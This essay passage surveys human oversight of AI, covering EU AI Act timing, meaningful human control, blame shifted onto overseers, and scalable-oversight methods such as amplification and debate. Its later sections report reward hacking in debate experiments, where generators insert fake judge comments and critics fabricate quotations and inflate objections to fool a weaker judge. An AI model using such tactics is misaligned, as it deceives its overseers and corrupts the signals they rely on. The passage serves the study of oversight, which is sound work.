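None of these duties applies yet, because the AI part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them. That part is already law, unlike the part on data protection. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as benefits and credit scoring, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make even their old systems comply by 2 August 2030. A benefits office that installed its software in 2026 could therefore wait until then without significantly changing its design. The regulation also relaxed the separate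 duty on AI literacy, so organisations must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

### Tracking and tracing

A caseworker with the training and authority the Act requires might still have no real control over what happens to the cleaner. Philosophers discuss this problem as one of "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons. Article 36, a British campaign group named after a treaty provision on new weapons, argued from 2013 that people must keep such control over individual attacks. Many governments and campaigners adopted the phrase without agreeing on what it required. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) describes how the legal discussion later spread from weapons to high-risk AI in general.

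Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control by two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing means that one can trace the system's actions to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

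Suppose the caseworker spends thirty seconds on the cleaner's file, reads "high likelihood of overpayment" and confirms the flag. One way to check tracking is to change the facts and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose a second file has the same score, but that claimant really was overpaid. If the caseworker would confirm both flags, the office is not responding to the one difference that ought to matter, and tracking fails.

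The office may respond very well to other reasons. For example, the caseworker speeds up if the manager raises the daily quota. The definition therefore depends heavily on which reasons count as "relevant", and deciding that requires law or moral argument. In a benefits office, the law of entitlement mostly determines which reasons are relevant.

Tracking doesn't require a caseworker. A few lines of code that check for duplicate wage entries would make the office respond to this reason without anyone opening the file. Thirty seconds might also be enough for a human reviewer if the screen showed the two identical entries side by side.

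The tracing condition gives a different result. The caseworker's name is on the confirmation, and she may well accept that she is answerable for it. But if nobody has told her how often the flags are false, she doesn't understand the system well enough to satisfy the condition. The manager who chose the threshold might satisfy it. If he knows the error rate and accepts responsibility for it, the wrong deduction traces back to him even though he has never seen the cleaner's file, and the caseworker's thirty-second confirmation contributes nothing to that.

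### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account applies to a whole system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an individual overseer needs to meet to reduce risk.

The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to change the system or its effects. She has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button is broken or if an office ignores her rejections by default. She also needs epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. She needs self-control to choose a course of action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means wanting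 to reduce the risk.

A caseworker who has thirty seconds to review each flag has causal power if the office honours her rejections. She lacks epistemic access because she doesn't have time to find the duplicate entry. Her self-control is doubtful under a heavy quota. Her intentions may have been good when she took the job, but if she must justify rejections in writing and not confirmations, she has a reason to hope that the flags are right.

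When a system outperforms its overseer, epistemic access is the condition most directly at risk. The overseer may have full power to stop the system and intend to use it well, yet be unable to tell when she should. Sterz and colleagues note the irony that organisations often adopt a system to improve on human experts and then appoint the same experts to supervise it.

A system that outperforms its overseer on average can still be worse in a particular case. The benefits software might judge most claims more accurately than the caseworker and still miss something that a phone call to the employer would reveal. Sterz and colleagues also require only sufficient knowledge, and a person can sometimes recognise a bad answer without being able to produce a good one. Epistemic access fails when the overseer cannot tell good output from bad, as when a mathematician cannot follow a proof. Manheim and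 Homewood want regulators and auditors to ask whether meaningful supervision is possible at all in a given deployment, and think in some cases no existing method is good enough.

### Blame for the nearest human

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. On their account, an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has fitting intentions. If responsibility requires knowledge and control, as they claim, it is a mistake to blame an overseer who had neither.

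Organisations often make this mistake. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the overseer's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it, even though the operator had limited control over what happened. On the Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux gave the example of two Boeing crashes. People first blamed the pilots, and only later understood that an automated system had kept pushing the nose down.

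*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a case in which Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the vendors bear more of the responsibility because they chose to introduce the tool.

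If the detective knew that most matches were false and was free to ignore this one, however, he seems to meet the first three of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, and blaming him is fair but incomplete. A caseworker who has thirty seconds to review a decision and does not know the error rate has a much better excuse.

Overseers may also feel less responsible than their employers say they are. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. What participants felt is a poor guide to who was really responsible, but an organisation that relies on overseers' sense of responsibility to keep them careful should worry if the job itself weakens that sense.

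### Green's argument

For Green, misplaced blame is one part of a wider case against making human oversight the main safeguard for government algorithms. He surveyed 41 policy documents, consisting of 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of guidance, and ten documents about contested American tools for assessing risk in criminal justice and child welfare. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as GDPR Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Seven require human input to be "meaningful". His argument runs roughly as follows:

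1. These policies let governments use algorithms in high-stakes decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. The condition protects people only if overseers can tell good recommendations from bad ones and act on the difference.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
4. So the condition does not provide the protection that justified using the algorithm.
5. It does reassure the public, and it moves blame from the leaders who chose the algorithm to the staff who operate it.
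6. So the policies legitimise flawed systems without fixing them.

The third premise rests on research into when people defer to machines and when they overrule them. Green applies this research to each group of policies. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions miss the many systems where an official already signs off, and they encourage other organisations to add token human approval. Policies that give officials discretion help little if officials tend to override recommendations they should follow. The policies that require meaningful input never define it, but they suggest that overseers should have authority to disagree, understand the algorithm and avoid depending on it. Green replies that many officials already have the authority and use it badly, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that over-reliance persists after training. He wrote before the EU adopted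 the AI Act, but Article 14(4) includes the same three elements, so his objection also applies to the final text.

Green is also sceptical of a popular test of whether oversight is real. European and British guidance treats an official's almost constant agreement with the software as a sign that the decision is automated. But the right rate of disagreement depends on how often the software is wrong. A perfect caseworker would reject 70% of flags when 70% are false, but only 2% when 2% are false, and the test would then suggest that her decisions were automated. Green argues that an agency should repair or stop using an algorithm that needs constant overriding.

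An unreliable human check may still be worth having. At the detection and cancellation rates assumed earlier, the caseworker would spare 133 of the 350 wrongly flagged claimants a false debt and leave 217 with one. That is a clear improvement over using the same software without a caseworker, provided she doesn't also reject many correct flags. But if the office would never have dared to use such poor software without a caseworker to cite as a safeguard, the 217 false debts result from the oversight policy.

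The argument therefore depends on what governments would do if they could not cite human oversight. Green's first example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, since a tool that is never allowed to change a decision has no use. One could read the ruling more narrowly, as a finding about Loomis alone, but then it offers little reassurance to a defendant whose sentence the score does change. In Green's other example, Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when critics objected.

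In these cases, officials used human oversight to defend the tools, but this doesn't show that they would have abandoned the tools without it. Robodebt is some evidence that they would not have, because the Australian government cut back human checking and went ahead anyway.

Green has another objection that doesn't depend on the third premise. He argues that some systems, such as facial recognition that expands police surveillance, would be unjust even if an overseer caught every error. Better oversight would make such a system harder to oppose. This is a reason to debate whether the system's purpose is just, and evidence about overseers' accuracy has little bearing on that question.

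### Institutional oversight

Green would keep humans involved, but he proposes that an agency should justify an algorithm in two stages before adopting it. In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision. Some uses cross a "red line", and the government should ban them. For other uses, whether to use an algorithm depends on how much the decision calls for individual judgment and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes.

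| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Humans mainly or solely decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | Humans alone decide |
| More trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm mainly or solely decides | Humans mainly or solely decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Deciding whether a claimant was overpaid mostly means applying rules to earnings, so it needs little discretion. But the benefits software is wrong about most of the people it flags, which puts the office in the top left cell. The office would have to show by experiment that caseworkers make better decisions with the flags than without them. Green suggests testing laypeople first, because that is quick and cheap, then testing the staff who would use the system, and continuing to monitor them after adoption.

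In the second stage, the agency publishes the report, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the agency may use the algorithm. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests something like the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and must respond to comments.

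This puts the burden of proof on the people who chose the system. Green thinks an agency should presume that human oversight doesn't work until it has evidence that it does. That position is easier to defend than the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, because it allows for exceptions. Green cites child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who managed to override many of their tool's errors. The second stage is probably the weak point, because a council can approve a bad system, especially if few residents read the report. Green concedes that getting the public to take part in such decisions remains an open problem.

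### Watching the overseers and redesigning the job

Laux also starts from the fallibility of overseers, but he concentrates more on how to organise them. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), he distinguished oversight that is part of making a decision, such as the caseworker's confirmation, from oversight that corrects a decision afterwards. He borrowed from democratic theory the idea that institutions should build in distrust of the people who hold power. His principles include collective decisions, limited terms of office, transparency and accountability to courts. In the benefits office, this might mean that a second caseworker rechecks a random sample of confirmations, that nobody reviews flags for years on end, and that the office publishes how often its reviewers are wrong. These measures are compatible with Green's, because Green's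 approval process mainly determines whether an agency should have the system, while Laux's principles would govern the overseers once it does.

Other researchers think people would oversee automated systems better if they were given more suitable tasks. Sterz and colleagues read the evidence on human oversight as mixed, since operators have caught automated systems' errors in some settings, and they describe one such task. The system produces a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, that answer is used. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, people and the system together were more accurate when people had to choose from the set. This design directs people's attention to the uncertain cases, but nobody reviews the case when the system produces a single answer that is wrong.

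*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions, using co-design workshops and work design theory, which studies how features of a job affect motivation and performance. An overseer who identifies with the role should see her contribution as meaningful, and mastering the work supports her epistemic access. A satisfying job may also encourage fitting intentions, although designers cannot prevent conflicts of interest. The benefits office could sensibly start by dropping the rule that only rejections need a written reason. It could also tell each caseworker which of her confirmations were overturned on appeal, so that she learns from her mistakes. Workshops are good for generating such ideas, but only a test with known errors would show whether they raise the detection rate.

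### What human oversight contributes to fairness

Catching errors is only one reason to keep a person involved. Corrêa and colleagues identify three claims in the literature that link oversight to fairness. One is that overseers can reduce bias and error, which Green disputes. Another is that oversight provides accountability, because a person can be liable for harm and an AI system cannot. Elish's work is a warning about the accountability claim, because it is much easier to find a person to hold liable than to make sure it is the right person.

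The third claim is that people bring empathy and attention to circumstances. Corrêa and colleagues describe a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns of a learning disability or of siblings who need care, and adjusts the assessment. The claim holds even if a system could predict exam results perfectly, because the teacher is deciding what the student's results should count for. But it requires a person who has time and is allowed to depart from the standard rule.

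Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act supports these aims only in part. They criticise the way it divides oversight duties between providers and deployers, and the lack of provisions on oversight by the organisation as a whole or any rule on how long oversight should last. They also warn that the explanations and transparency it relies on can encourage over-reliance. Article 26 requires an office to tell people when it uses a listed high-risk system in decisions about them, but neither it nor Article 14 requires the caseworker to speak to the cleaner, who could have said which weeks she had worked.

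## Scalable oversight: judging work the judge could not do

Most proposals for improving the caseworker's oversight give her more time or better information. Scalable oversight researchers also worry about outputs that a checker might misjudge even with all the facts.

### Too costly or too difficult

Dario Amodei and colleagues coined the term "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), where their concern was how long it takes to check an AI's work. In one of their examples, the owner of an office-cleaning robot could spend a few hours inspecting the result, but not every day, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to get, such as whether the owner looks pleased. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues gave the term its current meaning, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires (quoted in Bodkin, Sokhansanj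 and Hadfield, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026).

More money can solve the 2016 problem but not the 2022 one. If a mathematician needs a month to check each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, sixty mathematicians can check them all in about a year, but hiring sixty doesn't help if none of them can follow a proof. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* draws the same distinction between outputs that a developer can't afford to oversee and outputs that it could never oversee "even with infinite budget". The boundary is blurry in practice, because mathematicians who can't follow a proof today might be able to after five years of work on its techniques, and nobody can say in advance which proofs they will never understand.

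*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) points out that a developer can train a model on a judge's verdict or use the verdict to catch a bad output before anyone relies on that output.

A judge can be a poor filter but a useful training signal, or the reverse. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are random. It lets through 100 of every 1,000 bad outputs, which makes it a poor filter. But it is a tolerable training signal, because correct answers earn nine times the average reward of wrong ones. Suppose another is right 99% of the time but always accepts a proof that appeals confidently to "a well-known result". It works well as a filter as long as few proofs contain the phrase. But if a developer trains a model on this judge's verdicts, the model earns a reward whenever it uses the phrase, so it soon uses the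 phrase everywhere.

### Splitting the task, criticising it and learning from weak labels

Several methods are meant to help a judge reach a good verdict on a task the judge couldn't do. Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed one of them, iterated amplification, in 2018. Suppose a person has to find out whether a 400-page contract ever lets the supplier raise its prices. She splits this into a question about each chapter, gives each question to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. The developer then trains the model to produce the combined answer directly. The improved model assists with the next, harder round.

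Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in the same year, splits the evaluation of an answer into smaller tasks. If a model has drafted the contract, the person rating the draft gets help from one assistant that traces defined terms and another that looks for conflicting clauses. People trained these assistants earlier by rating their work on these smaller tasks, which are easier to judge. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes both methods as breaking a hard evaluation into parts that people can supervise and recombine.

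Both methods depend on dividing the task well. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) object that amplification relies on people to divide the task, which they may not be able to do when it is far beyond them, and that mistakes in recursive reward modelling may spread upward. If a conclusion needs 100 sub-answers to be right and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, all 100 will be right only 37% of the time.

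In critique, a model points out flaws in an output and the judge decides whether they are real. Confirming a sign error on line 40 is often easier than finding it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier work in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own outputs were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious whether critique gets easier or harder as models improve.

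Weak-to-strong training gives the judge no help at all. The developer trains a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels and hopes that it ends up better than the supervisor. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 20% of proofs at random. There is no pattern in the mistakes for the strong model to learn, so it may learn the difference between valid and invalid proofs instead. If the supervisor always misses sign errors, the strong model can learn to miss them too. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method in 2023 and measured its success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

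$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

GPT-4 was trained on labels from a model of about GPT-2's ability. On language tasks, with some changes to the training, it recovered much of the gap between that model's performance and its own when trained on correct labels. It recovered much less of the gap as a reward model for a chatbot, which is closer to what alignment researchers need.

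### A dispute over 1,024 invoices

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), hoping that a judge who couldn't check a whole answer could still check the one point on which the debaters' disagreement depends.

Suppose an auditor has 1,024 invoices and would need a minute to read each, or about 17 hours in total. Model A claims that they add up to £2,048,000. Model B says that this is wrong. In fact, invoice 700 is for £1,350, and A has counted it as £2,250. The debate goes as follows:

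1. A divides the invoices into two halves of 512 and states a subtotal for each. The auditor checks that the two subtotals add up to £2,048,000.
2. B names the half it disputes, which here is invoices 513 to 1,024.
3. A divides that half into two groups of 256 and states their subtotals, the auditor checks the addition, and B again names the group it disputes.
4. After ten halvings one invoice is left, since $1024 / 2^{10} = 1$. The auditor opens invoice 700 and sees £1,350.

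Two correct subtotals cannot add up to a wrong total, so if A's total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong at every stage. B has added up all the invoices, so it can trace the error to its source. If A's total is right and A states the correct subtotals, every path B can take leads to an invoice that matches A's figure. The auditor does ten additions and reads one invoice. For a million invoices, she would do about twenty additions and still read only one.

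The auditor learns that A's total is wrong but not what the correct total is, and checking B's figure would take another debate. This hardly matters for training, because if A earns a reward only when its total survives B's challenges, its best strategy is to state the true total.

This works only if B can add up all the invoices, the invoices are genuine, and B wants to win. If A and B cooperate, B can steer the auditor to an invoice that A counted correctly.

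### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in the class PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. Such a judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE contains the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If a single model gave the judge an argument to check, the judge could decide only the questions in NP, where every "yes" answer has a short proof. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

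The proof uses the fact that any PSPACE question can take the form

$$\exists x_1 \, \forall x_2 \, \exists x_3 \cdots \forall x_n \; \varphi(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n)$$

where each $x_i$ is either true or false, and $\varphi$ is a formula that anyone can evaluate quickly once all the values are fixed. In words: is there a value of $x_1$ such that, whatever $x_2$ is, there is a value of $x_3$ such that, and so on, $\varphi$ comes out true? It is like asking whether White can force a win whatever Black does. One debater claims that the answer is yes and picks $x_1, x_3$ and the other odd-numbered values. Its opponent picks the rest. The judge then evaluates $\varphi$ once. If the answer is yes, the first debater has a winning choice at every turn, and if it is no, the opponent does. With 100 variables there are $2^{100}$ possible combinations, and the judge looks at one.

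The theorem assumes that the judge evaluates that last step without error and ignores everything else the debaters say. A human judge may be tired, biased or charmed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that systematic errors by the judge could let a dishonest debater win.

Optimal play is also a lot to assume, because a debater might need more computing power than is feasible to find the winning choice. Elasky and colleagues describe a later answer, "doubly-efficient debate", which Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023. In these protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial computation, and a dishonest one gains no advantage from having exponentially more.

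### False arguments that nobody can refute

In the invoice example, B knew which half contained the error. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which an argument is false but no one, including the honest debater, can find the faulty step.

A quick test can show that a 600-digit product of two 300-digit primes is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer. Suppose model A claims that such a number has no factor between 2 and its square root, then divides this range in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. Model B can tell from the test that A is wrong, but not which half contains a factor. To refute A, B would have to guess the right half at each of about a thousand successive halvings, so A's false claim wins.

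Here the judge could run the quick test herself. The problem is worse when there is no quick test, for example when B has learned from a lot of data that a claim is wrong but can't show it. The judge can't just distrust long arguments either, because if the number were prime, an honest model could offer exactly the same argument, and it would be sound.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras answered with prover-estimator debate in 2025. As Guan and Hou describe it, the prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks the subclaim whose estimate it thinks is most wrong, and the two continue with that subclaim until they reach something simple enough to check. The prover earns a reward by exposing bad estimates.

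The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. Suppose the prover divides the range into 1,024 parts, and the estimator estimates that exactly one contains a factor. It gives each subclaim "there is no factor here" a probability of 1,023/1,024. Nobody could give more accurate probabilities without finding the factor, so a prover that can't find it either can't point to a bad estimate. But together the estimates imply that there is a factor somewhere, so the prover's overall claim fails.

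The drawback of this protection is that an honest prover can be right overall but unable to expose a serious mistake. If the number really were prime, an estimator could still give each part a probability of 1,023/1,024, and each estimate would be wrong by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The guarantee therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. A chain of 1,024 steps that must all hold is unstable, but an argument that rests on several separate lines of evidence may be stable. Guan and Hou list two further conditions: the claim must break down, in a manageable number of levels, into pieces the judge can verify, and the estimator must respond to the prover's strategy as well as possible. Prover-estimator debate thus deals with hidden flaws partly by giving up on true claims that have only fragile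 arguments. It is an open question how many important claims are like that.

Guan and Hou tried the protocol on language models, which they believe nobody had done in full before. They trained small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to debate questions about long passages, and a larger model checked the final subclaims. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover hardly changed during training. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, because incentives that work for ideal players may give real models too weak a signal to learn from. They may be right, but it is hard to tell from models this weak. In the sample debate they print, the subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator guessed close to 50% every time even though it had the passage. They also included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't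 test what the protocol was designed for.

### Weak models as judges

Most recent experiments use a weaker model as the judge, because it is cheap to run and can give thousands of verdicts. Results with human judges differ. The first large studies, in 2024, had mixed results. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who couldn't see the passage the debaters were quoting. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study, found smaller gains when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Some of the benefit in the earlier experiments therefore probably came from the debaters passing on evidence, not from better judgment.

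Many of these studies compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think this is too easy a test. Researchers often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so the comparison mostly shows that hearing both sides is better than often hearing only the wrong one. They also object to the usual measure, the judge's accuracy. A judge who accepted whatever answer the model chose would be very accurate, because current models are usually truthful, but would provide no oversight.

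They propose measuring how much better a model does by arguing for the truth:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after a model has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the same for the false answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the agent score difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything scores zero, as it should. In a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems and one judge model, debate scored best, and consultancy scored worse than the judge deciding alone.

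In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had models of different strengths play four oversight games: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for hidden backdoors in code, and a wargame. They measured the gap in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players; a player 400 points ahead is expected to score about 91%. According to a summary by Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

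Engels and colleagues studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each stage more reliable but require more stages. If each of ten stages succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 60% of the time.

Elasky and colleagues asked when debate helps a weaker judge who sees the whole problem. A proposer gives an answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge decides whether the answer is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer without a critic, so it never has to argue for an answer it would reject. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge who approves every answer scores 70% on accuracy but only about 41% on macro-F1.

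| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 points, not significant |
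| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 points, not significant |

Debate helped the judge in the larger Qwen pair but not in the gpt-oss pair, although the gap in problem-solving ability was about nine points in both. That gap therefore doesn't explain these results. Elasky and colleagues found that where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Where debate failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked less after a critique, often just summarising the disagreement. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit with less computation.

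With five pairs, this is a plausible hypothesis at best, as Elasky and colleagues accept. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) later added mathematics problems and found gains for the same three pairs. It describes the condition as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

Even capable judges don't always benefit from debate. Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about scientific and technological developments, and asked judges for an answer before and after each debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance ($p = 0.068$). Panels of machine judges didn't significantly improve group accuracy. In panels made up of copies of one model, a judge who alone had the right answer was more likely to give it up than a judge who alone had the wrong answer was to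 correct it.

### Training debaters against a judge

In all these experiments the debaters' weights were fixed. The original proposal was to train the debaters on the judge's verdicts, which is a much harder test of the judge because a model rewarded for convincing the judge can improve either by solving problems better or by learning what fools the judge. Researchers call the second reward hacking.

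Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated this pressure in 2026 without any training. For each question, it sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the ones that did best with a weaker judge. Without a critic, stronger selection on programming problems made solutions more convincing but less accurate. Showing the judge a critique reversed this, but selecting the most effective critiques added almost nothing. The test covered only 28 questions, and the selection was much milder than real training.

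Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, replaces the human raters of RLHF with a model. Here the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. One copy of the trained model, the generator, solved a problem, and another, the critic, argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times. The generator's reward was the share $r of the votes it won, and the critic's was $1 - r$. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

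They also trained a generator without a critic, and the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The generator learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and did so about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete. The judge's verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Applying the idea of a recovered performance gap,

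$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 45\%$$

The gain of two percentage points is small. The stability is more useful, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop at that point.

The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post with the same title as the paper, add that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers had to limit critiques to 50–150 words. Even then, the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because it got no reward for agreeing. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations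 and claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Letting the generator reply helped the weakened judge, but the generator also began using capitals and making accusations.

Kenton and colleagues think a critic will hack the judge unless something restrains it. They also discuss a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the generator's accuracy rose while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections.

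Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very worried about a critic that lies, because the developer discards the critic after training and keeps only the generator's first answer. They care whether the critic's attacks improve that answer. This standard is sensible, but it is quite different from the 2018 hope that the judge would learn the truth from the debate. The word limit is a more practical worry, because a critic with 100 words may not have room to explain the subtle errors that the judge most needs help with.

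The two experiments also had different results on whether the critic needs training. In Arcadia Alignment's experiment, a critic that simply followed instructions was enough. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and concluded that the critic and generator must learn together. Perhaps a fixed critic works until the generator has trained enough to get around it.

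All of this evidence comes from problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics so they could measure accuracy. But debate is meant for tasks such as open-ended research, where they expect a judge to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones. They plan to study such tasks next.

### Volume and circularity

Some critics think researchers have concentrated on the wrong difficulty. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the central case is an AI system that takes a great many actions, each of which a person could understand after a long investigation. The main constraint is then how much human time a developer can spend on each action. In 1,000 hours, reviewers can make 6,000 judgments of ten minutes or 100 judgments of ten hours. If powerful models can learn from few examples, the 100 careful judgments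 may be more useful. Review can also cause delays, since an agent may have to wait for a reviewer's approval before it continues.

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. They report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google say AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and they quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without AI help. If the staff couldn't, work on it would stop.

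Debate is partly a way to handle large volumes of work, as the invoice example shows. But training may require millions of verdicts, and a million debates at ten minutes each would take a person more than 80 working years. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore expect a current model, rather than a person, to judge its successor's debates, while people design the rules and audit the results.

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* raises a different objection to this. If the case for a new system's safety depends on the safety of the system that helped evaluate it, someone has to establish that the earlier system was safe, and the essay argues that nobody has. It also argues that developers should not build an "AI CEO" whose decisions people can't judge, and should concentrate on making AI reliable at simpler tasks that people feel competent to assess. On this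 view, scalable oversight looks a lot like research into making AI more capable. The essay does allow one use for AI assistance, as a second safety check, where a developer releases a system only if both unaided and assisted people judge it safe.

A commenter replied that building a system smart enough to run a company is dangerous whether or not anyone gives it the job. If developers train such systems only on results they can measure, the systems will get better at manipulating the measurements. The commenter would rather stop developers from building larger models than discourage people from aligning them. The essay's author answered that the two aims are compatible.

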